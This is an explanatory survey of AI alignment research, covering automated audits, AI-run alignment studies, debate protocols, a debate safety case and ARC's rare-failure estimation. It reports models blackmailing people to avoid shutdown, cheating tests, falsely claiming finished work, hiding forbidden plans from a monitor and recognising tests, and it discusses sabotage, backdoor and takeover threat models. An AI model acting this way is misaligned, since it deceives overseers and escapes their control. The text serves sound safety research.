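Leike was nervous early in 2025 because developers were using far more reinforcement learning than before, and one long-standing worry was that this would produce agents that pursue their own goals and deceive people about them. The first models trained this way gave him some reason for concern. Claude Sonnet 3.7 cheated on programming tests, OpenAI's o3 lied a lot, and most of the models he lists were willing to blackmail people to avoid being discontinued. He wrote an internal memo about these concerns, which he says "didn't age well".

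Leike became more hopeful because of automated audits. In an audit, one AI puts the model under test into a scenario, such as an imminent shutdown that it can prevent only by harming people, and tries to get it to misbehave. Another AI grades the transcript. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, scored much better than the Claude models released that May, and Opus 4.5 improved on it in November. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was about level with Opus 4.5. Leike concludes that simple interventions work very well. Anthropic made some training data against agentic misalignment, such as the blackmail, and he reports that the rate of such behaviour has been essentially zero since Sonnet 4.5.

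A model might also pass an audit because it recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic studied this partly by looking inside its models, and found a dataset that had made Opus 4.5 much more likely to suspect a test. Once the company removed the dataset, the model was less suspicious and less misaligned. This counts against the idea that the improvement came mostly from models behaving well when they suspected a test. However, Leike calls the audit very imperfect and doesn't vouch for other companies' models. Anthropic also uses audit results to decide what to fix, so the scores could improve faster than the behaviour they are meant to measure. Carlsmith considers training a model against a detector very different from using the detector only to check the result.

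The improvement doesn't extend to every kind of failure. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' figures for two models released after Leike's essay. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tries to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claims to have finished the task in 29% of samples.

Leike himself says researchers are still working "on easy mode", because they can read and understand what their models produce. Once they can't, he expects the work to feel like raising a score they can't inspect and don't fully trust. His team spent much of 2025 on hard tasks without clear success criteria and made little progress. He doesn't think this has to block the plan. An AI doing alignment research at a human level would be working in the field his team knows best, so the team could follow its work. And if people could in principle work out how to align a superintelligence,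 so could an AI as good as they are.

By January 2026, Claude was writing almost all of the team's research code and reading most of the transcripts. In an informal poll, alignment managers at Anthropic said they would give up 10–25% of their staff rather than lose the tools. Leike forecasts that small improvements will turn such a model into a human-level researcher, and that safeguards can keep up along the way. He cautions that alignment is not yet solved, even if it is solvable, and that automated research might speed up capabilities so much that little time is left to solve it.

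### Barak's version, with people still doing the work

Boaz Barak also thinks that models have become more aligned as they have become more capable, though he thinks they haven't improved enough to match the higher stakes. The graphs in his *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) show his intuitions rather than data. Developers still haven't solved dishonesty, reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the intended task) or attacks by determined users.

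He thinks the best news may be that alignment has kept improving past the point where people can reliably supervise everything themselves. Models don't show much scheming or collusion, so developers can use them to monitor one another. If models began to scheme or collude more, he writes, it would be hard even to measure alignment, because they already know a lot about their own situation. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic shares the favourable view of most current models, but not the expectation that the rest of alignment will be easy.

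Barak rejects the idea that current alignment is good enough for an automated researcher and that "the AIs can take it from here". He thinks the field needs ways to turn more computing power into better honesty, better monitoring and closer adherence to what people intend, and that finding them will take many rounds of experiments rather than one clever idea that an AI might supply. AI can help with these experiments, but companies will keep deploying it where more is at stake, including in capabilities research, so people can't wait for it to solve alignment. Barak's route therefore relies less than Leike's on the third step of the plan, but just as much on people being able to tell whether each round of experiments has worked.

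### The August 2026 study

People can test whether AIs can already do part of this research. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) reports that AI agents outperformed human researchers at finding ways to train a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that reduces safety failures such as sycophancy with minimal human intervention.

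A larger study followed in August. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave copies of Claude Opus 4.8 ten kinds of bad behaviour to train out of small models with roughly two to seven billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. Another version of the study has the bolder title *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The ten failures were:

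- sycophancy, or giving in to a user's mistaken belief
- compliance with jailbreaks
- prompt injection, or obeying instructions hidden in the data that a model processes
- power seeking
- deception
- hallucination
- social bias
- privacy violations
- reward hacking
- concealing uncertainty

For each failure, four agents surveyed the literature, and then five automated researchers worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a training method, wrote a short paper on it before seeing any results, trained the small model for about half an hour on one processor, and shared the score with the others. A monitor, also Claude Opus 4.8, read the code beforehand and rejected methods that used test data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model.

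Three to five public benchmarks measured each failure. For every benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the possible improvement a method had achieved:

share of gap closed = (score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

They combined the shares with a geometric mean, which penalises uneven results. A method that closed 80%, 80% and 10% of three gaps would score 40%, compared with an ordinary average of 57%. If a method made no improvement on one benchmark, its whole score was zero. They also disqualified any method that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

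The automated researchers closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. In all ten cases, the leading method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the researchers had never seen. The selected methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The trained models did better in almost every comparison in audits by Petri, a tool that simulates conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. But when the automated researchers optimised against only one benchmark, the result did not generalise. Their success therefore depended on people having already built several good measures of each failure.

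#### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also recruited 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in technical AI safety, each of whom had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours to devise a method and submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the best automated method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. An automated researcher cost about $4 an hour, and the people were paid $150.

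Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was uneven. The people submitted one idea without seeing its score, while the agents saw their scores and tried again. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 noisy measurements, which biases it upwards. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general abilities, so the agents had little to beat. Chen and colleagues add that researchers at the leading laboratories, with more time and resources, might have done better.

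On deception, Anthropic reports that automated researchers closed 85% of the gap and human researchers 20%, but the human figure is an average over six people's proposals. The best automated method was 20% better than the best human one. Chen and colleagues take these results as support for a division of labour in which people choose the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find. They do not treat the results as a direct comparison between automated and human researchers.

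The agents mostly improved on known ideas. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods had the model learn from its own non-sycophantic answers, a technique that builds on published work. Starting from a human researcher's idea made no clear difference in a comparison of 30 runs with such an idea and 30 without.

Chen and colleagues also confirmed that agents cheated on 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4%). In most of these cases, the agent re-ran an unchanged model hoping to score higher by chance, which one agent described in its reasoning as "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Other agents tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of the 39 methods was reported as a success. Anthropic thinks it caught most of the cheating because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such intentions in its reasoning, but warns that future models may not.

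#### A weaker model aligns a stronger one

One experiment in the study resembles the third step of the plan more closely. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to fix all ten failures in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model (the two score 156 and 158 on a general index of capability). In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested over 50 solutions. The best used about 2,400 training examples and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect audit score. The version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released after its full alignment training closed 72%.

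This is one of the few results that show a weaker model improving a stronger one. But the early version had already received some training on alignment-relevant data. Sonnet 5 worked towards a good score in Petri audits, and success was then measured with Petri audits of the same ten failures. Nobody tested whether the improvement would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. The experiment also covers only one step, between two models of nearly equal ability whose work people could still read.

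### Where the scores run out

Chen and colleagues chose these failures because benchmarks for them exist, and they warn that their results may not carry over to research that is hard to supervise. An agent can't optimise against a failure that nobody has noticed. Other failures may appear only when a model has been working on its own for days, so each test would take far longer than half an hour of training. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment would then improve more slowly than capability, because feedback on capability is easier to get.

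Carlsmith sorts research into three kinds by how people can evaluate it. In the easiest kind, they only have to see whether a number has gone up. In what he calls normal science, they have to interpret experiments and check mathematics, which is harder, but scientists have a good record of doing it. In what he calls conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasts of the distant future, people have no such test before they have to rely on the results. They can only think and argue about them, and humanity's record of doing that is much weaker. The August study is of the first kind, but a decision to trust a superhuman successor will rest partly on conceptual research, because somebody has to judge whether all the tests together are enough.

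Leike expects more of the field to become measurable. Researchers already score weak-to-strong training by the share of a strong model's abilities that survives when a weaker model supervises it. They can measure how well safeguards hold up by having AIs attack them. In other areas, he suggests they could write a set of criteria, optimise against it, and revise it until it was hard to cheat. Bowkis and colleagues reply that metrics invented by AI agents are more likely to contain flaws that people don't spot. Every later project that optimises for a flawed metric would inherit its flaws.

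Carlsmith proposes automating the testable work first. He is hopeful about this because experiments on AI models are fast and researchers have unusually good access to the models. The automated researchers could then run huge numbers of experiments on how to evaluate the rest of the work. For example, they could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data and see whether physicists from other fields can use the model to reproduce them. They could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and test which kinds of AI assistance help people catch them. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that an alignment MVP won't require major untestable conceptual advances. That is also a forecast, and he considers it plausible that the effort fails through bad evaluation, scheming or lack of time.

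### Is checking easier than doing?

A common reply to these worries is that checking work is easier than producing it. Anyone can multiply two numbers to confirm that they are factors of a third, even if finding them took a supercomputer. In alignment research too, people might be able to recognise a good method they would never have thought of. Carlsmith adds that anyone who thinks people could solve alignment by themselves already assumes that people can recognise a solution.

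However, he points out that this shows only that they can judge research by other people. A scientist who reads a colleague's paper usually has good reason to believe that the colleague was trying to get it right. With an AI, the reader may lack that reassurance and has to rely more on the paper itself. Human judgement hasn't settled existing disputes either. Carlsmith quotes Yudkowsky's complaint that people have spent ten years unable to tell whether he or Christiano is right about alignment, even though both are honest.

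Bowkis and colleagues argue that the checks could fail even if no AI ever schemes. If people train an AI on their own approval, its remaining errors will tend to be ones people don't notice. Some may also be unlike human errors. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. In most sciences, later work exposes such mistakes, as it did with the ether that physicists once thought carried light. In alignment, though, developers might deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the error.

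They also worry about how people combine results that are individually sound. Suppose that each of ten tests would miss a scheming model one time in five. If the misses are independent, all ten tests miss it about once in ten million cases. If the tests share an assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, and all of them miss the model when it is false, the chance that all ten miss is at least 5%. One reader similarly commented on Leike's essay that science corrects itself partly because different groups make different mistakes, and that a field staffed by copies of a few similar models would lose that protection. Leike suggests that models replicate their most interesting findings many times, which would catch lucky results but not a mistake that every copy makes.

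This is a strong objection to judging each piece of research separately and then adding up the verdicts. It doesn't show, and Bowkis and colleagues don't claim, that people can never check an AI's research. They want AI that performs reliably on tasks people can't score, either because good performance on easier tasks carries over predictably or because a method of scalable oversight breaks the hard tasks into easier ones. They regard both approaches as unsolved, since some of the smaller tasks would still need judgement and existing methods can't recombine uncertain, correlated answers.

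Like Carlsmith, they propose experiments on problems that experts can judge and other people can't, so that the experts' answers can be used to test whether a method of checking works. These experiments could show that AI assistance lets people check work that is far beyond their own expertise. But they would still need human experts to supply the right answers, and there won't be any such experts for research beyond the best human level.

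## The view that guarantees can be proved for systems trained as they are today

UK AISI's alignment team and the researcher Geoffrey Irving want to combine theorems with experiments, and consider neither enough by itself. They would prove that an idealised training process produces a system that answers honestly, then gather evidence that real training comes close to the ideal.

Irving helped invent debate at OpenAI, later worked at Google DeepMind and then became UK AISI's chief scientist. He left in 2026 and co-founded Resolution, originally called Sequent Research, a nonprofit that works on aligning superintelligence.

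### Irving's argument for doing theory

Irving explained his reasoning in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast. He said the leading AI companies all plan some mixture of training models to have good character, using models to supervise models, and watching closely for bad behaviour. He thinks this could work, but that nobody has a strong argument that it will. While models are weaker than people, people can usually tell when a model has done something wrong and correct it. Once models surpass people, they increasingly have to supply the training signal themselves. Irving expects a "phase shift" in how models behave at that point, and all of the companies' evidence comes from before it.

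He gave two examples of training that carried over badly to new situations. At DeepMind he worked on Sparrow, a chatbot that mainly answered factual questions and was fairly good at avoiding racist remarks. When the team trained it to write poetry as well, it kept racism out of its factual answers but would readily write racist poems. His second example was a program that learns the board game Go by playing only against a weak opponent of fixed strength. It learns tricks that beat that opponent, then loses badly to a strong one. A network that trains against a judge of fixed strength could likewise learn to beat the judge instead of doing the task.

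The interviewer, Tom Reed, objected that Sparrow was a weak model and that stronger ones should generalise better. Irving replied that they may, but that companies rely on this too heavily. Reed also suggested that a weak judge would hold back a model's capabilities as well as its alignment. Irving answered that developers can repair failures of capability. While DeepMind was developing its Go program, AlphaGo, one version reached an apparently superhuman rating by playing against itself and then lost to a person, so the developers changed something and tried again.

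Suppose that one generation of models in five fails. A failure of capability leaves the company with a useless model and some lost time, but after a failure of alignment the model may take over, leaving the company no second try. If one generation in five were misaligned, five generations in a row would all be aligned only about a third of the time.

The phase shift is still a conjecture. The Go example shows that a fixed judge fails, but the companies plan to strengthen the judge along with the model. Irving objects that there are many ways to do this, that some probably fail beyond human level, and that nobody knows which.

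He argues that researchers can study that future in advance in roughly three ways. They can experiment on the strongest models available, as the companies do. They can design small experiments that reproduce an obstacle they expect at superhuman level. Or they can write a mathematical model of a superhuman system and work out whether a training method would succeed on it. He thinks the companies do hardly any theory because experiments have served them so well. But today's models can debate for only a few turns before their accuracy decays, while people can argue for hours, so experiments with debate don't yet test the situation that matters.

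Irving hopes theory will show that one algorithm overcomes a particular obstacle and another doesn't. Companies could then try the algorithms at scale. He doesn't expect theory to certify a finished superintelligence. He thinks a proof that every known method fails would also be valuable, as a reason to slow down. Resolution is trying approaches from several fields, from learning theory and complexity theory to philosophy, and plans to automate much of the work. A computer can check a proof, so theory avoids some of the difficulty that Bowkis and colleagues see in automating alignment research. But a computer can check only that a theorem follows from its definitions. People still have to judge whether the definitions describe real training, and Irving considers finding good definitions the creative part of the job.

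### Debate between unlimited debaters

Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to train AI on questions that people can't judge directly. One system answers a question and defends its answer, while another attacks it. In most versions, they repeatedly break the disputed claim into smaller claims and continue with one of those, until they reach a claim simple enough for a person to judge. The person's verdict decides the reward for both systems.

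*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a large change to a piece of software. One AI writes the change, and another reviews it and claims that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first AI traces the function's steps, and the reviewer disputes one of them, a call to an outside library. The first AI cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the version in use differs from that documentation. A person can then settle the dispute by looking up the version, without understanding the rest of the code.

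The 2018 paper used complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them, to work out how far debate could extend a person's judgement. It modelled the person as a judge limited to polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps the judge can take grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. If both debaters play optimally, this judge can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if the computation takes exponentially many steps. One such problem is working out which player can force a win from a given position in the game Hex, however large the board.

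The reason is easiest to see with a long computation. Suppose it takes a billion steps, and one debater, the prover, claims that it ends in "yes". The prover states what the computer's memory contains halfway through. If the final answer is wrong, at least one half must contain an error. The challenger picks a half that does, the prover states what the memory contains at its midpoint, and so on. After 30 rounds they have reached a single step, which the judge can check.

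*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that the judge doesn't have to read the whole debate. For every problem debate can decide, the number of places the judge needs to check grows with the logarithm of the problem's size, so doubling the size adds only a constant number of checks.

The 2018 result requires the challenger to know which half contains the error. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) point out in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* that finding the error may take far more computation than the prover used to make the split. This doesn't matter if both debaters can solve any problem in PSPACE, but no real AI system can.

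### Obfuscated arguments

Beth Barnes discovered how serious this is in experiments at OpenAI, where human debaters argued about physics problems before a judge who didn't know the answers. Barnes found and fixed several flaws in the rules but couldn't fix one. A dishonest debater could win with a long, complicated argument that sounded right, because neither side could find the mistake in it. The honest debater could only say that there must be a mistake somewhere, and the dishonest debater could reply that anyone who knew of one could point to it.

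An obfuscated argument is a false argument split into so many steps that even an honest expert cannot find the flawed one in feasible time. Suppose an argument's conclusion depends on all 1,000 of its steps being true, and exactly one is false. The honest debater can be certain that the conclusion is false and still consider each step 99.9% likely to be true. If it challenges a step at random, it picks a true one 999 times in 1,000, the judge confirms that step, and the dishonest debater wins. Even 1,000 separate debates would have only about a 63% chance of finding the error. If the dishonest debater defends the false step with 1,000 smaller steps, only one of them false, the chance of finding the error in a single debate falls to one in a million. The judge can't always side with whoever suspects an error, because a dishonest challenger could then defeat every long argument that is correct.

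Brown-Cohen and colleagues give an example from mathematics in which both debaters know the right answer. Let x be the product of two huge prime numbers. A quick test shows that x isn't prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. A dishonest prover claims that x is prime, divides the smaller numbers into intervals, and claims that none of the intervals contains a factor. The challenger knows that one of these claims is false. To find out which, it would have to factor x, and much of modern cryptography relies on that being infeasible.

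In 2024, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras avoided the problem by using doubly-efficient debate, which is efficient for both the honest debater and the judge. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) describes how it works with cross-examination. The prover claims that a randomized computation outputs "yes" at least two-thirds of the time. It goes through the computation one bit at a time and states a probability for the next bit. The cross-examiner either accepts the probability, and the protocol draws the next bit, or stops the debate and says the probability is wrong. The judge then checks only that probability, and whoever was right about it wins. If the cross-examiner never stops the debate, the prover wins.

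An honest debater with limited computing power can win this game because every step is simple enough to check. But the prover has to write out the whole argument in steps that simple. For the software change, it would have to document how and why every piece of the code works. A computation of a billion steps needs a record of a billion steps, whereas recursive debate needed only 30 rounds.

### Prover-estimator debate

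Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras returned to recursive debate in 2025 and gave the prover's opponent an easier job. This opponent, the estimator, doesn't have to find the mistake. It only has to say how likely each part of the argument is to be true. The game runs as follows:

1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator states a probability that the true answer is "yes".
2. The prover says whether the estimator's current probability is too high, too low or about right.
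3. The prover breaks the question into a few subquestions, with an agreed rule for combining their answers.
4. The estimator assigns a probability to every possible combination of answers.
5. The protocol draws a set of answers from those probabilities and applies the rule. The prover gains if the result differs from the estimator's earlier probability in the direction the prover named, and loses if it differs in the other direction. The estimator's reward is the exact opposite.
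6. The prover chooses one subquestion, and the game returns to step 2 with the estimator's probability for that subquestion.
7. At the last level, human judgement takes the place of the estimator's probabilities.

For example, suppose the estimator gives a claim a 90% probability of being true, and the prover marks this as too high. If the estimator's probabilities for the subquestions imply a probability of only 60%, the prover gains 0.3 on average, multiplied by the stakes for that round, which rise from round to round. An estimator that misjudges the main question must eventually contradict itself or the human judge, and an honest prover then wins back more than it has lost.

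In the 1,000-step argument, the estimator can rate the conclusion as almost certainly false and give each step a one-in-1,000 chance of being the false one. These figures are consistent with one another. To earn a large reward, the prover would have to find a step where the estimator is badly wrong, but the prover can't locate the error either. It will almost certainly choose a true step, for which the estimator's figure is off by only 0.001. The liar therefore loses under the new rules, whereas under the old ones it won if nobody could find the flaw.

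The main theorem has two parts. Both use d for the number of levels and ρ (rho) for how fragile the prover's argument is.

Completeness means that if the prover can answer every subquestion and its argument is no more fragile than ρ, an honest prover earns at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on average, whatever the estimator does.

**Soundness.** For every strategy of the prover, some estimator of limited size keeps the prover's average reward to at most a/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η, where a is the share of questions the prover answers correctly and η is a margin that a larger estimator can reduce.

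Completeness may fail on a small share of questions. Together, the two parts mean that a prover that is right 90% of the time can earn at most about 90% of the reward guaranteed to an honest one, provided η is small. A prover that maximises its reward must therefore almost always be right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that it correctly answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of questions at every equilibrium in which the prover commits to a strategy and the estimator then makes its best reply. This is a guarantee in the limit of resources, for questions drawn from a fixed distribution.

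The soundness proof starts with an estimator that guesses uniformly. Whenever the prover can tell the estimator's probabilities from the truth, the proof adjusts them, and after a limited number of adjustments the prover can no longer tell the difference. Nobody could run this procedure, because every adjustment requires knowing the true answers. It proves that a suitable estimator exists and isn't too large, but training has to find it another way.

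An estimator that is "not too large" can still be very large. The proof's bound on its size grows with 1/η², which is about 170 billion when ρ = 4, there are five levels and ε = 1%. These values guarantee that the prover is right at least 95% of the time. The bound also includes a factor that grows exponentially with the number of subquestions per level, so that number has to stay small. The bound is a worst case, and a trained network might work at a much smaller size.

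Brown-Cohen and colleagues add that developers could tell from the prover's average reward whether training had worked, because a dishonest prover can't reach the threshold. That holds only if the estimator also plays well, since a prover could earn a high reward by lying to a poorly trained estimator.

### Arguments that survive small errors

The theorem covers only questions for which the prover can find a sufficiently stable argument. Suppose each sub-answer is wrong with probability at most ε, and the errors may be related in any way. The argument is ρ-stable if these errors change its conclusion with probability at most ρε.

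Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the example of a claim that most studies support a drug. If two-thirds of the studies support it, a critic would have to overturn a quarter of those to remove the majority, so ρ is 4. But if only 50 of 99 studies support it, overturning any one of those 50 is enough, so ρ is 50. A chain of 1,000 steps that must all be true has a ρ of 1,000.

An early version of the theorem was wrong because it defined stability using conditional probabilities. It should have used the probability that each sub-answer, taken by itself, is wrong. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the error, corrected it and joined the paper as authors. A safety case that depends on a theorem therefore also depends on how well people have checked the proof.

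In October 2026, the same three researchers and Brown-Cohen published a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. The prover breaks its claim into subclaims and commits to an answer for each. The challenger calculates how fragile this breakdown is, and the prover loses at once if the fragility exceeds an agreed limit ρ. Otherwise, the challenger picks a subclaim at random, with weights that depend on how the subclaims combine. The process repeats on that subclaim, and so on until a person judges the last one. The challenger doesn't need to know which subclaims are false.

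Li and colleagues prove that if the prover's original answer is wrong, each round moves the debate to another false claim with a probability of at least 1/ρ, unless the prover has already lost. After d rounds, the prover is caught with a probability of at least 1/ρᵈ. With ρ = 4 and three rounds, that probability is at least one in 64, so about 300 repetitions would catch a wrong prover at least 99% of the time. By comparison, if every claim rested on 99 subclaims, checking everything would take nearly a million judgements. The new protocol also gives a guarantee for each individual question, whereas prover-estimator debate gives one only on average. It also makes honesty each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, which should make training more stable.

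Li and colleagues also show that no protocol can do much better if it uses human judgement only by asking for verdicts. Together, the challenger and the judge need on the order of ρᵈ verdicts. For the 1,000-step chain this is about 1,000, which is no better than checking every step. So under either protocol, verifying a true argument of this kind takes many verdicts. If the limit on ρ is low, the prover loses even when it is right, unless it can find a sturdier argument. Rejecting a true claim is safer than accepting a false one, but it makes debate less useful.

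How much this matters depends on which questions people need answered. Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention an "optimistic hope" that fragile arguments, such as mathematical proofs, can be separated from sturdier ones, such as scientific findings that rest on a lot of noisy evidence. If they can, debaters could prove the mathematical subclaims in a form that a computer can check, and use prover-estimator debate for the rest. The paper leaves open whether all the relevant questions divide this way. Some important safety questions also seem to depend on fragile arguments. The claim that a program contains no backdoor is false if a single line creates one, so a line-by-line argument for it has the same form as the 1,000-step chain. The prover could add overlapping tests so that less depends on any one piece of evidence, but tests are unlikely to find a backdoor that opens only for one secret input.

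Irving himself said in the interview that there is still no good solution to obfuscated arguments, and that no scalable oversight method now in use definitely works at scale.

### The debate safety case

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out what else developers would have to show before they could rely on such a theorem. Irving is one of the authors. They imagine that an AI company uses a slightly superhuman agent for AI research, and that the agent might sabotage the work, for example by reporting false results. Debate trains the agent to be honest. The argument that this makes it safe rests on four claims, and each needs some mathematics and some observation:

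| Claim | Mathematical part | Empirical part |
|---|---|---|
| **1.** Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game. | A proof that debaters with realistic computing power can play such an equilibrium, and results on whether training can find it | Signs that training has converged, and evidence that the model isn't avoiding strategies that would earn more |
| **2.** At such an equilibrium, the agent is wrong in at most a small fraction of cases. | A proof that the game gives nearly the same answers as an exhaustive debate | Tests of human judges and of the models that imitate them, and evidence that real questions have stable arguments |
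| **3.** The error rate stays below ε during deployment. | A bound on the total loss if training continues | Checks that retraining happens often enough and works as intended |
| **4.** An error rate of ε can't cause an unacceptable outcome. | A calculation of how many bad actions to expect | Expert analysis of how many bad actions sabotage would take, and of whether the agent can escape |

At an equilibrium, neither debater can raise its average reward by changing its strategy. The theorem about prover-estimator debate proves part of claim 1 by showing that a suitable estimator exists. It is much less certain that ordinary training finds such an estimator. Algorithms can quickly solve games of this type when the whole game can be written out as a table, which isn't possible for a game between neural networks. Training could also fail through exploration hacking, and Buhl and colleagues call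 the lack of a guarantee against it a major gap.

Claim 2 depends most on mathematics. Nobody can check all of the agent's answers against the truth, since debate would be unnecessary if they could. Buhl and colleagues therefore compare the game with an imaginary debate that follows every possible argument and counterargument and has a judge rule on each. Just as one game of Go between strong players gives some evidence of which moves are best, a single line of debate between strong debaters should show how the exhaustive debate would turn out. This could be proved for a protocol that avoids obfuscated arguments.

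However, the exhaustive debate might reach false conclusions. Random mistakes by the judges should average out over training, but systematic ones won't. Researchers could measure the systematic ones in mathematics, where they can look up the right answer, though judges might make different mistakes in other fields. A prover might also use a word in different senses in different subclaims, and a judge who sees only the last subclaim wouldn't notice. Some true claims, such as an experienced researcher's judgment that a project is promising, may have no step-by-step argument. Buhl and colleagues aren't sure how to show that the relevant questions have stable arguments, and leave that piece of evidence blank.

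### Honest answers and tolerable errors

Buhl and colleagues use "honesty" to mean giving correct answers. This is narrower than alignment, but it matches the theorems, which concern yes-or-no questions that have a right answer. The sketch covers conceptual and empirical questions about AI research and excludes value judgements, partly because people's judgements about the research questions should be less systematically biased. Honest answers can help control what the agent does, because its trainers can hold a debate on whether an action is the right next step for answering a research question, or whether a finished paper contains untrue claims.

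Developers using this approach also don't have to define scheming. If they trust the reward, they only have to show that the model gets nearly all the reward it could. But a paper can mislead people without containing a false sentence. How far honesty leads to aligned action is one of the sketch's open problems.

The restriction to settings where single errors are tolerable is needed because some errors are permitted, and a scheming model could place them where they do the most harm. Buhl and colleagues therefore assume that every error has the worst possible consequences. If an agent takes 10,000 actions in one run and gets one in 1,000 wrong, it will take about ten bad actions. That is acceptable if sabotage requires 100 bad actions, but disastrous if it requires only one.

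The setup in the sketch is designed so that sabotage would require many bad actions. The agent works in a datacentre with no outside connection, for perhaps 12 hours at a time, and then sends out something like a research paper. A separate copy of the model checks the paper in several debates, and the developers use it only if it passes every one. They then reset the datacentre so that errors can't build up from one run to the next. Meanwhile, debates about the agent's actions continue, and developers keep retraining it on the results. Retraining can correct a drift in behaviour only after some bad actions have occurred, which is another reason why the setup requires that no single action be catastrophic.

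Buhl and colleagues accept that the most dangerous superhuman systems probably won't meet this condition, and that even the restricted argument isn't strong with current techniques. They think it would be most useful for early systems that do alignment research under tight restrictions, which would support the step-by-step plan that Leike and Carlsmith describe. For more dangerous settings, they suggest having the system propose many candidate actions and debating them before it takes any. They acknowledge that this would lower the error rate but wouldn't fully solve the problem where a few errors are enough to cause a catastrophe.

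## Other routes to a guarantee: explaining networks, cautious prediction and learning theory

The theorems about debate describe the outcome of a training game. Other researchers hope to prove results about the network that training produces, a predictor that has no goals of its own, or an agent learning to act in an unknown world. Like the work on debate, this research aims at claims that would still hold for very capable systems.

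### Explaining a network instead of sampling it

Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, in 2021. He usually proposes a training method, looks for a plausible story in which it produces an AI that deceives people and resists correction, and rejects the method if he finds even one. For example, suppose an AI predicts what a set of cameras would show after each possible plan, and people rate the predicted videos. A capable AI might find a plan that secretly takes over the cameras and shows a pleasing fiction, which people would rate above any real outcome. Christiano didn't know whether this would happen, but he couldn't rule it out, so he kept looking for a better method.

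This is much faster than running experiments, and a method that survived wouldn't depend on lucky facts about how networks generalise. But failing to think of a story isn't a proof, and nobody has defined which stories count as plausible.

#### A failure that sampling misses

In many of these stories, the model behaves well on everything its developers try and badly on something rare. In a talk, *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025), ARC's Jacob Hilton gave the example of a model that checks everything it reads for signs of the current year. It behaves normally until it concludes that the year is 2032, and then it does something completely different. To trigger this in a test, developers would have to forge convincing documents from 2032. They don't know who will be president then, but they could fill in such details at random and hope that a few of the documents trigger the behavior.

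Suppose that a model fails on one document in a billion. A million tests have a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, and a billion tests still miss it 37% of the time. Tests that find no failures can't distinguish this model from a safe one. They also can't distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰, an example that *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) gives. Yet a service that used the model to process a billion similar documents a day would fail about once a day, and far more often once real documents from 2032 arrived.

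Now suppose someone looks inside the model and finds that it misbehaves only when three particular neurons fire together. Each neuron fires on one document in 1,000, so if they fire independently, all three fire on (1/1,000)³ of documents, or one in a billion. About 100,000 documents are enough to measure each neuron's rate to within roughly 10%, and nobody has to observe the failure itself.

The calculation assumes that the three neurons activate independently. If the same documents set off all three, the failure could occur on one document in 1,000, a million times more often than the estimate. ARC therefore has to account for how the parts of a network interact as well as each part individually.

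#### The matching sampling principle

ARC wants an algorithm, called an estimator, that can do this for any network. Its input would be the network's weights and an explanation of their structure, written in a formal language. The explanation might be as long as the network itself and just as incomprehensible to people. ARC also requires the estimator to be "mechanistic". ARC has no exact definition of this term, but roughly, a mechanistic estimator never relies on the assumption that the network behaves similarly on examined and unexamined inputs.

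Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* states the conjecture behind this work:

**Matching sampling principle.** For every type of network there is a mechanistic estimator G, and for every set of weights θ there is a short explanation π, such that for every ε > 0:

average over c of [G(θ, π, c, ε) − μ(c)]² ≤ ε² × average over c of V(c)

Here c is a randomly chosen question about the network, μ(c) is the true average of the network's output for that question, and V(c) is the variance of that output across inputs. G may use about as much computation as running the network 1/ε² times. The right-hand side is the expected error from sampling 1/ε² inputs, so G has to be at least as accurate as sampling for about the same computation. The question is random because otherwise the explanation could just contain the answer.

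An estimator that only matched sampling would also miss the one-in-a-billion failure. ARC hopes that an estimator that matches sampling even on networks with no structure to exploit will do far better than sampling on trained networks, which have plenty of structure. Developers could then search for the inputs most likely to cause a catastrophe, estimate its probability, and train the model to reduce the estimate.

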